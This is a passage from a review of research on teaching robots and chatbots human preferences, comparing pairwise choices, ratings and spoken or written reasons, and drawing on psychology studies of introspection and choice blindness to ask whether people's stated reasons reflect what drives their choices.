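Blair and colleagues help each person work out what they mean, and build a separate reward model for each. Their program groups a large collection of trajectories by similarity and shows the person a typical example from each group. The person says in a few sentences whether the behaviour was respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features they are using and suggests others. For example, it might guess that someone cares about orchard boundaries and suggest that picking up garbage could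 matter to them too. The person responds and can revise their earlier explanations.

Next, the program looks for the trajectory that it finds hardest to judge. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, define its uncertainty as

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

The uncertainty is 0.90 if the language model gives the two labels probabilities of 55% and 45%, and 0.10 if it gives them 95% and 5%. The person explains the most uncertain case, and the whole conversation goes into the prompt of a language model that serves as the reward function. This model gives a new trajectory a 1 if "respectful" is the more probable label and a 0 otherwise. Because it reads the whole trajectory, it can handle conditions such as "garbage before apples", which a sum of moment-by-moment measurements would miss.

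The researchers tested this on the farming task. They also tested it with nine other people on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The table shows how well each method predicted each person's labels. Guessing would score 50% in the farming task.

| Method | Respectful farming | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
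| Explanations with the reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from the same person | 59% | 79% |

The dialogue helped in both tasks. In the farming task, a dialogue with only four explained examples also beat 30 labels, which is impressive given how differently people understood respect. With the car dilemmas, however, the labels did much better. People agreed more about the dilemmas, and the network received each one as a list of 26 measurements, so it didn't have to learn what mattered. Labelling was also faster, taking about 12 minutes for 50 dilemmas, while the dialogue took more than 18.

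It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from reflection, because the version without the dialogue used what the same people had said before they reflected, so it also had less text to work with. Several participants said the program's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues see this as people clarifying their values, but a suggestion about garbage could also give someone a concern they would never have had otherwise. The researchers didn't train any farmers or cars with the learned rewards, so participants couldn't check whether they liked the results.

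Some judgements also can't be put into words. One participant settled three or four of the hardest car dilemmas on "first instinct" or "vibes". A label still records those decisions, even though an explanation can't convey much of the instinct behind them.

### Judging a machine's account of one's values

A robot in somebody's home will also hear plenty of talk that isn't meant to teach it anything. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) studied whether a language model could work out people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people in their twenties texted a chatbot for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in a standard survey of 19 values, such as security, tradition and achievement, by rating 57 statements from 1 to 6. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the survey on their behalf.

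By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. On average, they rated a map of the topics and feelings in their chats 3.95 out of 5 for how accurately it represented their values. But when they compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one based on their own survey answers to the one from the language model. The model's ratings of the values exactly matched participants' own 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Participants often objected more to the strength of a rating than to its direction. One said, "It's a good try, but 6 is not the number I'd give."

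The survey isn't a perfect standard either. One person who preferred the model's chart had misread some of the questions, and another thought she had chosen too many answers in the middle of the scale.

Another part of the study compared words and scores more directly. The language model stood in for each person and answered questions such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. It used the person's chats in one version and only their 19 survey scores in another. People then rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 0% for "not like me at all" to 100% for "very much like me". Answers from the chats averaged 77%, those from the survey 73%, and those based on random values 51%. The chats captured personal details and tone of voice better, but a month of conversation gave only a small advantage over a survey.

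The model also tended to treat silence as indifference. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned it. When he read the model's reasoning, he began to agree with it and said that he didn't think about the subject. The model also gave nature a 2 for a participant who cared a great deal about it. A robot that learned this way could conclude that someone who complains only about slow coffee doesn't mind what happens to the laptop.

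## How much explanations add when data and effort are matched

Someone who picks A and types "B went too close to my laptop" does more work and gives the robot more data than someone who only picks A. A learner given 200 choices with reasons will probably do better than one given 200 choices alone, even if the same effort spent on extra choices would have helped just as much. PREDILECT learned more from 200 comparisons with reasons than a competing method did from 400 without, but this saves a person time only if giving a reason is quicker than making another comparison. Annotators in Freeform Preference Learning spent about 2.7 times as long on each pair of videos as they would have spent answering one overall question.

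A fair test would give both methods the same amount of human time. Few experiments do this exactly, but several come fairly close, and we can calculate what to expect.

### Bits per answer and bits per minute

The most information an answer can carry depends on how many answers are possible:

maximum bits = log₂(number of possible answers)

| Answer | Possibilities | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 bit |
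| Score from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Reason tag from a list of eight | 8 | 3 bits |
| Comparison plus reason tag | 16 | 4 bits |

A comparison with a tag can therefore carry four times as much information as a comparison alone. But an answer carries the most information only if all possible answers are equally likely. If people pick the same tag half the time and spread the rest evenly over the other seven, the tag carries 2.4 bits instead of 3.

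A written sentence has no such low limit on the information it can carry, but much of that information is about wording. "B went too close to my laptop" and "B got rather near the computer" differ in nearly every word but give the robot the same information about the reward. A sentence is useful only if it contains information that changes the robot's estimate of the reward and that the choice didn't already provide.

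Suppose the coffee robot is trying to learn whether a person would accept at most two or at most six extra seconds for each 10 cm of added clearance. By the earlier calculation, the person's response to an offer of 60 cm for 24 seconds gives it 0.72 bits. Someone who accepts will cite the laptop, and someone who refuses will cite the time, so the reason adds no information beyond the choice.

Suppose the robot has to learn whether the person cares about the laptop or just likes slow robots. Both kinds of people would usually choose trajectory A over B, so the choice provides only about 0.01 bits of information. But they would usually name different features as their reason, according to Basu and colleagues' formula, so the reason provides about 0.72 bits.

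These figures still have to be divided by the time each answer takes. White and colleagues' participants made about one comparison every 7 seconds. Suppose picking a tag adds 4 seconds and typing a sentence adds 20.

| What the robot wants to learn | Comparison only | With a tag | With a typed sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade-off | 6.2 bits a minute | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| The cause | 0.1 bits a minute | 3.9 | 1.6 |

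Asking for reasons makes the robot learn the trade-off more slowly but the cause many times faster. These rates apply only to the first question, because a person adds less by mentioning the laptop a second time. It would therefore make sense to ask for reasons early and then mostly for choices. ReCouPLe's results fit this, since it did nearly as well when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason.

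### When people overlook the difference

A person's choices between two trajectories can look like coin tosses because the trajectories are equally good. They can also look that way because one trajectory is much better in a way that is easy to miss, such as keeping the cup level when the other tips it for half a second. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding attention to the choice formula. Leaving out a term for habits such as favouring the first option, it becomes

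P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(attention × (R(A) − R(B))))

The number for attention is like the number for how reliably a person chooses, except that it can vary from question to question. When attention is zero, the answer still carries a full bit of information because it is unpredictable, but none of that information is about the reward.

The robot needs many more comparisons when attention is low. Suppose two trajectories differ by one point. To identify the better one with 95% confidence, Xing's formula requires at least 4 comparisons if attention is 1, but at least 325 if attention is 0.1.

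Uneven attention can put the options in the wrong order. Suppose A is worth 2 points, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, so people choose B over C 88% of the time. A's advantages are subtle, so people choose A over either B or C only 60% of the time. Most people choose correctly in every pair, but the usual method ranks B above A because B's large win over C outweighs A's two narrow wins. More answers of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

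Xing looked for signs of the problem in 15,001 votes on chatbot answers and found more inconsistency between pairs than chance would explain, especially for coding questions. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could combining votes from people with different tastes.

Directing people's attention can make their comparisons more useful. Merker and colleagues' robot learned much more from the same ten comparisons per task when it named the feature it was unsure about, especially if it also kept what it had learned from demonstrations. Asking people for reasons may also focus their attention, which could explain the more consistent choices in Basu and colleagues' pilot study. Some of the benefit of asking "why?" might therefore come from better choices, which a robot could use without understanding the explanation.

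### Remarks against comparisons on a real robot

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, tested language feedback against comparisons using a robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook while avoiding a pan on the stove. Ten people gave 20 answers with each method. They watched two attempts and picked one for a comparison, or watched one attempt and typed a remark such as "move farther from the stove" for language feedback.

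Like ReCouPLe, the program turns both the attempt and the remark into lists of numbers. Adding them gives an imaginary attempt that follows the advice. The program assumes that the person would prefer this attempt to the real one and to the attempts that other remarks would have produced, so one remark yields several comparisons. The second assumption is based on the person's choice of remark. If someone mentions the stove when they could have mentioned speed, the distance from the stove was probably more important to fix.

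People took 11.3% less time per answer with language, including typing. This saving is small given that they watched half as many attempts, so typing must have used up much of the time they saved. They also gave higher ratings to the behaviour the robot learned from language. Extra effort cannot explain this advantage, since language took less time for the same number of answers.

The test was still not entirely even. The robot picked the attempts to show at random, and it would have learned more from each comparison if it had chosen them carefully. The language method also depended on earlier training with 321 recorded attempts and about 500 sentences, and it struggles with remarks about objects that weren't in that data. Nine of the ten participants were satisfied with how time-efficient language was, while only one was satisfied with the time efficiency of comparisons. However, eight found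 comparisons convenient, and six found language convenient.

### Ease of use is not accuracy

For some people, effort matters more than it did in these experiments. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, worked with ten adults with partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen and said how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay.

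Each person used three methods in varying order. A questionnaire asked them to choose settings for seven situations and took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Giving feedback in their own words, by speech or text, took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The full set of pairwise comparisons had 153 questions, but people answered only about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes.

Participants rated free feedback as easier than comparisons on every measure of a standard workload survey. Compared with the questionnaire, they found it less demanding mentally and physically and thought they had done better, but their average effort and frustration were slightly higher. The researchers attribute the higher averages to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before.

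The comparisons were easy to beat because the researchers asked about every pair instead of choosing informative ones. CRED's user study needed only six questions per task. The questionnaire is harder to beat. If people chose among three levels for each of the three settings in all seven situations, their answers could carry up to 33 bits of information in about four minutes, or 8 bits a minute, versus at most 1.4 bits a minute for the comparisons. Simple scales can be very efficient when designers already know what to ask about. Shankar and colleagues reply that somebody has to write a new questionnaire for every new ability or situation.

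A language model turned the spoken and written feedback into rules for the robot. Participants generally agreed that the resulting settings suited them, and three occupational therapists judged that the rules were safe and matched what people had said. But the researchers never tested these rules against what the robot would have learned from the questionnaire or the comparisons, partly because nobody finished the comparisons. The study is good evidence that free feedback is less tiring than a long series of comparisons, but not that a robot learns more accurately from it.

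### Reasons against a plain control

To compare what robots learned, Nayak and colleagues collected 350 choices between pairs of simulated drives over rough ground, along with reason tags such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". They trained reward models on the same choices with and without the tags, then added each learned reward, multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2, to the task's built-in reward.

They also tried a regulariser, an extra penalty that requires nothing from people:

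penalty = average of (reward at each moment)² + average of (change in reward between moments)²

Choices between whole drives leave the reward at each moment uncertain, so a learner can fit those choices with rewards that are very large or change sharply from one moment to the next. The regulariser discourages both. Three judges then chose between drives without knowing which method produced them. The table shows how often they preferred each method's drives.

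| What the reward model learned from | Learned reward × 0.1 | Learned reward × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regulariser | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and regulariser | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Compared with choices alone, adding reasons nearly doubled the judges' preference rate at the lower setting and almost tripled it at the higher one. The regulariser alone raised it slightly more at the lower setting and much more at the higher one, and adding reasons to the regulariser did not raise it further. With both reasons and the regulariser, the robot kept the greatest average distance from obstacles at each setting. It also reached the goal most often at the lower setting, in 78.3% of attempts compared with 75.0% for the regulariser alone. But at the higher setting it succeeded less often than with the regulariser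 alone, in 73.3% of attempts compared with 81.7%.

The reasons may have had much the same effect as the regulariser. The network had to predict the tags as well as the choices, which would leave it less freedom to learn erratic rewards. Training it on randomly shuffled tags would help test this. If shuffled tags worked as well as real ones, the content of the reasons would not have mattered. Without a control like this, or at least a regulariser, an improvement over plain comparisons is weak evidence that a robot has learned anything from people's reasons.

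### Three kinds of data about the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbots, matches different kinds of data more closely than any study in robotics. Annotators rated two answers to the same prompt, chose the better one, said how much better it was, and wrote a justification. The researchers trained versions of a single language model on 6,766 of these pairs, then tested how well each version picked the better answer in 2,985 new tasks.

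| What the model learned from | Test score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices | 91.5 |
| Choices and their strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then choices and their strength | 93.7 |
| Written justifications, followed by the choice | 88.1 |
| Choices alone, in the same format as the justifications | 90.0 |

Ratings and choices did about equally well once the model accounted for the strength of each choice, and combining them worked better than using either alone. One reason the combination helped is that annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

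Models trained on written justifications scored much lower than those trained on ratings, partly because of the format. The models trained on justifications wrote out a verdict after seeing both answers, whereas the models in the first four rows gave each answer a number. The fairest comparison is therefore between the last two rows, where leaving out the justifications improved the score by about two points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model can infer why people prefer an answer, and that this works better than imitating their explanations.

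The overall scores combine tasks with opposite results. On tasks where the model had to tell a great chat answer from a good one, which most resembled the training data, justifications led to 82.2% accuracy and choices alone to 80.0%. On mathematics and programming, justifications led to 84.9% and choices alone to 90.9%. What the model learned from explanations of ordinary chat answers seems to have transferred poorly to technical subjects.

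Even the models trained only on choices may have benefited from the justifications, because everyone who made a choice also had to justify it and may have thought harder about it. The researchers also caution that the data set was small and the justifications were free-form, so more structured explanations could give a different result.

### Explanations written by a machine

In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied whether an explanation helps a program predict a person's rating. A large language model, rather than the raters, wrote the explanations, assessing each item on several criteria. A smaller model learned to write similar explanations, and another learned to predict the human rating from the item and its explanation.

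The researchers then trained the small explainer further. They rewarded it according to

reward = log P(actual human rating | item and explanation)

If an explanation raises the predicted probability of the person's actual rating from 20% to 50%, the reward rises from −1.61 to −0.69. The table shows the correlation between predicted and human ratings, where 1 means the program ranked everything exactly as people did and 0 means no relationship.

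| Task | No explanation | Copied explanations | Explanations trained to predict ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Success in getting harmful advice from a chatbot | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Readers' enjoyment of books | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Quality of generated images | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Copied explanations helped with summaries and images but made predictions slightly worse in the other two tasks. Explanations helped in all four tasks only after the extra training. The gain was largest for summaries, where the program learned from Reddit posts but judged summaries of news articles. This fits the argument that explanations help most in situations the training data did not cover.

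Another language model checked whether the explanations for the first three tasks were specific and relevant. It accepted similar shares of the copied and specially trained explanations, for instance 83.7% and 84.6% in the chatbot task. An explanation can therefore seem specific and relevant without being the most useful one for predicting what a person thinks.

No person explained a rating, and the large model's explanations contained knowledge that the small model lacked, so these results are not evidence about the value of asking people for reasons. They do suggest that robots could sometimes get the benefit of explanations without extra human effort.

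### Replacing one with the other

Well-chosen scales can sometimes reveal things we might expect to learn only from an explanation. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024), 24 students sat beside a customer while a robot waiter served them both. The customer, played by a researcher, was either polite or rude, and the robot was independently polite or rude. After each of the four combinations, the students rated the robot's behaviour from 1 to 5.

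| Robot | Customer | Friendly | Justifiable | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Polite | 4.71 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Polite | Rude | 4.54 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Rude | Rude | 1.71 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Rude | Polite | 1.58 | 1.87 | 1.83 |

The students found a rude robot unfriendly however the customer behaved, but they thought its rudeness much more justifiable when the customer had been rude first. A robot that learned only from the friendliness scores would miss this, but one that also had the justifiability scores could learn it without explanations. The researchers also asked for written answers, partly to find out whether people expect robots to treat others as they are treated. The scores captured the effect of provocation because the researchers already suspected it mattered and varied the customer's behaviour to test it. Someone explaining their view could have mentioned provocation without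 being asked about it.

If a robot could work out a person's score from their explanation, it would not need to ask for both. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) tested this in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, using surveys of 9,977 baseball fans. The survey asked fans to rate their day at the ballpark from 0 to 10 and, immediately afterwards, to explain their rating. A language model then estimated each score from the explanation alone.

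The estimate was exactly right 36% of the time and within one point 67% of the time, but always guessing 9 would have been within one point for the 49% of fans who gave a 9 or a 10, and for everyone who gave an 8. The correlation of 0.82 between estimated and actual scores is more informative. The estimates account for about two-thirds of the variation in the scores, so the explanations clearly contain much, but not all, of the same information.

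The estimates were also about one point too low on average, largely because people who had enjoyed the day often wrote about what went wrong. For example, the model predicted a 5 for a fan who gave a 10 and said everything was great, but complained about paying $40 for parking.

Better software did little to close the gap. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), the same three researchers gave the model more careful instructions, including not to put too much weight on isolated complaints. They work for the company whose platform ran the analysis. The new instructions raised the share of estimates within one point from 67% to 69%, and switching to a newer model removed the gain. The text mattered far more. The better models came within one point for 83% to 86% of clearly positive explanations but only 42% to 44% of those that mentioned problems. A robot owner who complains about one near miss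 with the laptop may be just as happy overall as the fan who complained about parking, and the robot could learn that from a quick score.

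## Whether people's stated reasons match what moves their choices

Learning from explanations works only if people know why they chose as they did. When the coffee drinker picks trajectory A and says "B went too close to my laptop", the robot learns as if the laptop influenced the choice. Psychologists have been testing this kind of assumption since at least the 1970s, and many of their results cast doubt on it.

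### Plausible reasons that were not the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered. In a similar study, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured those on the right.

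People also cite influences that made no difference. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. They rated the film much as students who watched without the noise did, but 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. People can also reverse cause and effect. Students who watched an interview with a cold, intolerant teacher disliked his accent and appearance, while those who saw the same man act warmly found them attractive. The students who saw the cold version insisted that his accent and appearance had made them dislike him. Someone already annoyed by a robot's slowness might likewise complain that its path looks careless.

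Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason judge what would be a plausible cause instead of recalling the actual one. They are right when the real cause happens to be both noticeable and plausible. People can therefore correctly cite a robot's near miss with a laptop, but they are unlikely to cite the side of the screen on which a video appeared, because it is neither noticeable nor plausible as a cause.

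Their best evidence comes from a passage in a novel about a mother who accidentally lets her baby drown. Students found the passage just as moving without a description of the baby's messy crib, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect. If explanations are guesses that any outsider could make, a robot could get most of them from a language model without asking the person.

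These studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may also have denied an influence because it sounded silly and they didn't want to look foolish.

A stated reason can be true even when something else also affected the choice. In one study, memorising word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" doubled the share of students who later gave related answers, such as naming Tide as a detergent, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave the related answer would have given it anyway, so their reasons may have been correct.

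*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their own results do not hold up after accounting for participants responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), the stocking study tests whether people know the psychological causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. Someone might know that they compared all four pairs and settled on the last one without knowing why it looked best. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help us teach a robot people's preferences, because that requires knowing the causes.

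### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then handed them a picture and asked why they had chosen it. Each person did this 15 times, and in three of those trials the researchers used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

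The researchers call this choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say no experimental research programme had taken up. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the effect as widely replicated, including with consumer choices, moral decisions and symptom reports.

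Invented reasons are also hard to spot. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference in certainty, specificity, emotion or complexity between the reasons people gave for their real choices and those they gave for swapped ones. A robot therefore couldn't filter out invented reasons by keeping only the confident and detailed ones.

Even so, people can invent a reason after a trick without usually inventing their reasons. Some participants in the 2005 experiment mentioned features that the face they were handed did not have. They may have been remembering what they liked about the face they had chosen.

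More recent evidence suggests that many people notice the swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps straight away. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 84% of the swaps, including most of those they had let pass, and rarely said a pair had been swapped when it hadn't. Ten people objected to the first swap, but 31 later identified it. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures they hadn't objected to, which is consistent with surprise.

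People therefore seem to know their own choices better than the 2005 results suggested, but the explanations they give may still be unreliable. Ten people never objected to a swap, and eight of them said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped pictures. Nine of the ten thought the swaps were part of the experiment. They apparently knew what they had chosen but defended something else because the task seemed to require it. An annotator who sees the wrong robot video labelled as their choice might do the same instead of reporting the error. Designers could reduce this risk by offering answers such as "I didn't choose this" and "I don't know why".

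### How a sincere mistake becomes a wrong weight

Suppose another coffee drinker is bothered mostly by the whine of the robot's motor but hasn't realised it. Each extra decibel takes away 0.8 points, and each 10 cm of clearance from the laptop adds only 0.2. They watch two trips that take the same time. One is quiet and stays 60 cm from the laptop, while the other is 5 decibels louder and passes 10 cm from it. The quiet trip is 5 points better, 4 from the noise and 1 from the clearance.

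Under Basu and colleagues' formula, people usually name the feature that contributed the most, so this person would mention the laptop about 5% of the time. But they sincerely mention it 95% of the time, because coffee near a laptop is such an obvious worry.

Suppose the robot already knows from the person's choices that the quiet trip is 5 points better. It interprets every sentence correctly and uses the same formula to work backwards from the reasons. For people to name the laptop 95% of the time, clearance would have to contribute about 3 points more than noise:

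clearance + noise = 5

clearance − noise = 3

The robot infers that clearance contributed 4 points and noise 1, when the reverse is true. It gives clearance a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.2, and noise a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.8. The strict version of ReCouPLe, which is meant to attribute the whole preference to the stated reason, would push the weight on noise towards zero.

Collecting more reasons only makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer. Its estimate of the clearance weight would be 0.8, give or take about 0.09 after 100 reasons and about 0.01 after 10,000. Random errors cancel out over many answers, but this person makes the same mistake every time because it comes from their idea of what a sensible reason is. Asking other people may not help either, since they probably share that idea.

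The robot would learn more from a few choices between a quiet trip close to the laptop and a loud one well clear of it than from thousands of further reasons. This person would pick the quiet trip about 95% of the time, while the robot would predict the opposite.

### Whether explaining changes the judgement

Asking for reasons can also change what people prefer. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of trained experts. Wilson and Schooler proposed that these students focused on whatever was easy to put into words and adjusted their opinions to match.

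If giving reasons also changes people's choices about robots, that is worse than giving a wrong reason for a sound choice, because the mistake can no longer be detected from the choice. A person who talks themselves into caring about the laptop may start choosing loud trips that keep the robot away from it. The jam study is limited, though, because a student can disagree with the experts and still be right about which jam they enjoy.

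Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an effect in the opposite direction in *RobotArena ∞*. They say that requiring a written justification made people's annotations more accurate. To rank programs that control robot arms, they showed crowdworkers two simulated attempts at a task and asked which was better, collecting 8,749 comparisons.

However, the researchers support this claim with only one sentence. They give no accuracy figures and describe no group that chose without writing, so we can't tell how large the effect was or whether the writing caused it. Participants also had to pass a quiz by judging at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly, which would have raised accuracy by itself. The instructions asked people to describe what each robot did before they chose, which is different from justifying a choice. A person has to watch the carrot to write that a robot dropped it, and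 the researchers say they asked for explanations to increase engagement and attention.

Both effects could be real. People can easily say whether a carrot reached a plate, but much of what makes a jam pleasant is hard to describe. Writing down reasons first might therefore help people judge whether a robot spilled the coffee, but distort how they judge whether it moves in a way that is comfortable to sit beside.

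The RobotArena ∞ team could test this fairly easily, since its quiz already uses pairs with known answers. It could randomly assign people to choose immediately, to describe both attempts before choosing, or to choose and then justify it, and count the errors in each group. The test would need harder pairs than the quiz's, which were deliberately easy.

### When people correct a machine's account of them

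There is also evidence that people know something useful about their own reasons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) studied 450 people who judged everyday moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. A language model wrote possible reasons for choosing various options, then condensed them into ten dimensions for the dilemmas, such as privacy, and ten for the films, such as emotional depth. The study then estimated how much each person cared about each dimension.

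Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, about 300 of the people in each study saw three statements of what the program would infer from it, such as that they liked highly emotional films. Some could keep or remove each statement, while others could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "skip" to "love".

The program looks for weights that fit both the choices and the edits, by making this total as small as possible:

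penalty = mismatch with the choices + (μ/2) × (distance from the weights implied by the edits)²

μ sets how much the edits count, and a further term, ignored below, keeps all the weights small. The result is roughly a weighted average. Suppose a person's 20 choices suggest a weight of 0.2 on humour, while their edits suggest 0.8. If the choices count three times as much as the edits, the final weight is (3 × 0.2 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.35. With 200 choices, the choices would count 30 times as much as the edits, and the final weight would be about 0.22.

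Enough choices can therefore override a mistaken statement, but not if the features always vary together, for example when every quiet trip also stays clear of the laptop.

To test the edits, the researchers predicted each choice from the same person's other choices, with and without the edits. The table shows how many percentage points the edits added to prediction accuracy.

| What people could do | Moral dilemmas | Films |
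|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each statement | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Pick a level on the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The edits improved accuracy in three of the four cases, and the small drop in the fourth could easily be chance. We would not expect these improvements if people's statements had nothing to do with what moved their choices. The edits helped most when the program had seen only a few choices.

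But this task was easier than explaining a choice from scratch, since people only had to recognise whether a suggested statement was right. The edits may also have influenced the choices they helped to predict. Someone who has just confirmed that they love emotional films may then pick one to be consistent. Testing the edits on choices made a few weeks later would reduce this problem.

Using the language model's ten dimensions instead of ten random ones produced a larger improvement for people who only made choices and gave no statements. Accuracy rose by 8.1 points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that outsiders can guess much of what people would say about their reasons, though the edits show that people can still add something about themselves.

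In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared reasons people wrote themselves with features a program had found. They analysed seven datasets of preferences, mostly between chatbot answers. For each dataset, the program learned up to 32 ways the two answers in a pair tend to differ, such as one using a list and the other paragraphs. About four of these applied to a typical pair. A language model described each difference in words, and the researchers then checked which differences predicted people's choices.

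Only one of the seven datasets, Community Alignment, allowed these features to be compared with people's explanations. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the person's explanation mentioned at least one of the four differences that applied to that pair. The model found such a mention in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen differences that did not apply.

The match shows that, unlike the people judging identical stockings, these people often mentioned real differences between the options. It doesn't show that those differences influenced their choices, because the program found the differences by comparing the answers, without using the choices. The judge also ignored direction, so someone who said they liked a discussion of AI would count as matching the feature "does not discuss AI".

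A better test would check whether the features a person mentions predict that person's later choices more accurately than the features they don't mention. Movva and colleagues already estimate separate weights for individual annotators on some features, so this test seems feasible.

Their study also found a pattern that could lead to causal confusion. In Community Alignment, an answer that emphasised environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The researchers looked at examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, as when someone wanted ideas for a formal outfit. If annotators had explained that sustainability had nothing to do with their question, the cause would have been clear.

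### Reporting a cause or saying what should count

People give reasons both to report what caused a choice and to say what they think should count. If someone reporting a cause blames the laptop when it was the noise, they are mistaken, and the robot should try to correct for that. But somebody who takes a biscuit every afternoon and asks the robot to bring fruit hasn't misreported anything, because they are saying what they think should count.

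The best argument for treating explanations as reports is that people have to live with the result. If the robot believes the person who blames the laptop, it will keep its distance but go on whining, and they will stay annoyed without knowing why. People are also quick to approve of descriptions that don't predict what they do. In the film study, those who could keep or remove statements preferred the summary of their tastes that used their edits, and rated its predictions as more accurate, even though the edits did not improve accuracy when the researchers tested it. (The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because people judged summaries made with preset values for settings such as μ, while the researchers tuned those values later for the accuracy test.)

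However, people's choices depend partly on things nobody would want a robot to act on. For example, a person might tend to pick whichever video is on the right but explain each choice by saying that the robot kept clear of the laptop. The explanation would be false, but a robot that learned the true cause would know only that this person likes the right-hand side of the screen. A robot that followed the stated reason would at least do something the person could defend. This fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that preferences are only evidence about people's values.

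However, a reason that conflicts with someone's choices isn't necessarily an ideal they hold. The remark about the laptop was wrong about the cause. If the person learned that the motor's whine was bothering them, they would probably agree and ask for a quieter motor, rather than want the robot to act on their remark.

One way to tell these cases apart is to vary one thing at a time to find the real cause of the person's choice, then tell them what it was and ask what the robot should do. The table shows how this might go.

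| What moved the choice | Reason the person gave | Response to learning the cause | What the robot should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor noise | The laptop | "Yes, it's the noise" | The choices |
| Position on the screen | The laptop | "That shouldn't count" | The stated reason |
| A liking for biscuits | "I want to eat more fruit" | "I know, bring fruit anyway" | The stated reason |

The test needs a control group that is told a false cause for its choices, because people may accept whatever they are told about themselves. Grassi and colleagues note earlier reports that showing people a false version of their choices can change their preferences and even their political attitudes. If people accept false causes as readily as true ones, the robot can learn very little from their agreement. A reflective dialogue like Blair and colleagues' would need the same control.

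Choice-blindness experiments could also test whether giving a reason creates a preference. Researchers could secretly swap the robot video a person chose for another, ask half the participants to explain the choice, and have everyone choose again a week later. If only those who gave reasons moved towards the swapped video, explaining would be part of the cause. Someone who wants explanations to report causes would call this effect contamination. Someone who thinks explanations express commitments could reply that people often make up their minds by giving reasons, though it is hard to see why a robot should honour a commitment that began with researchers deceiving the person.

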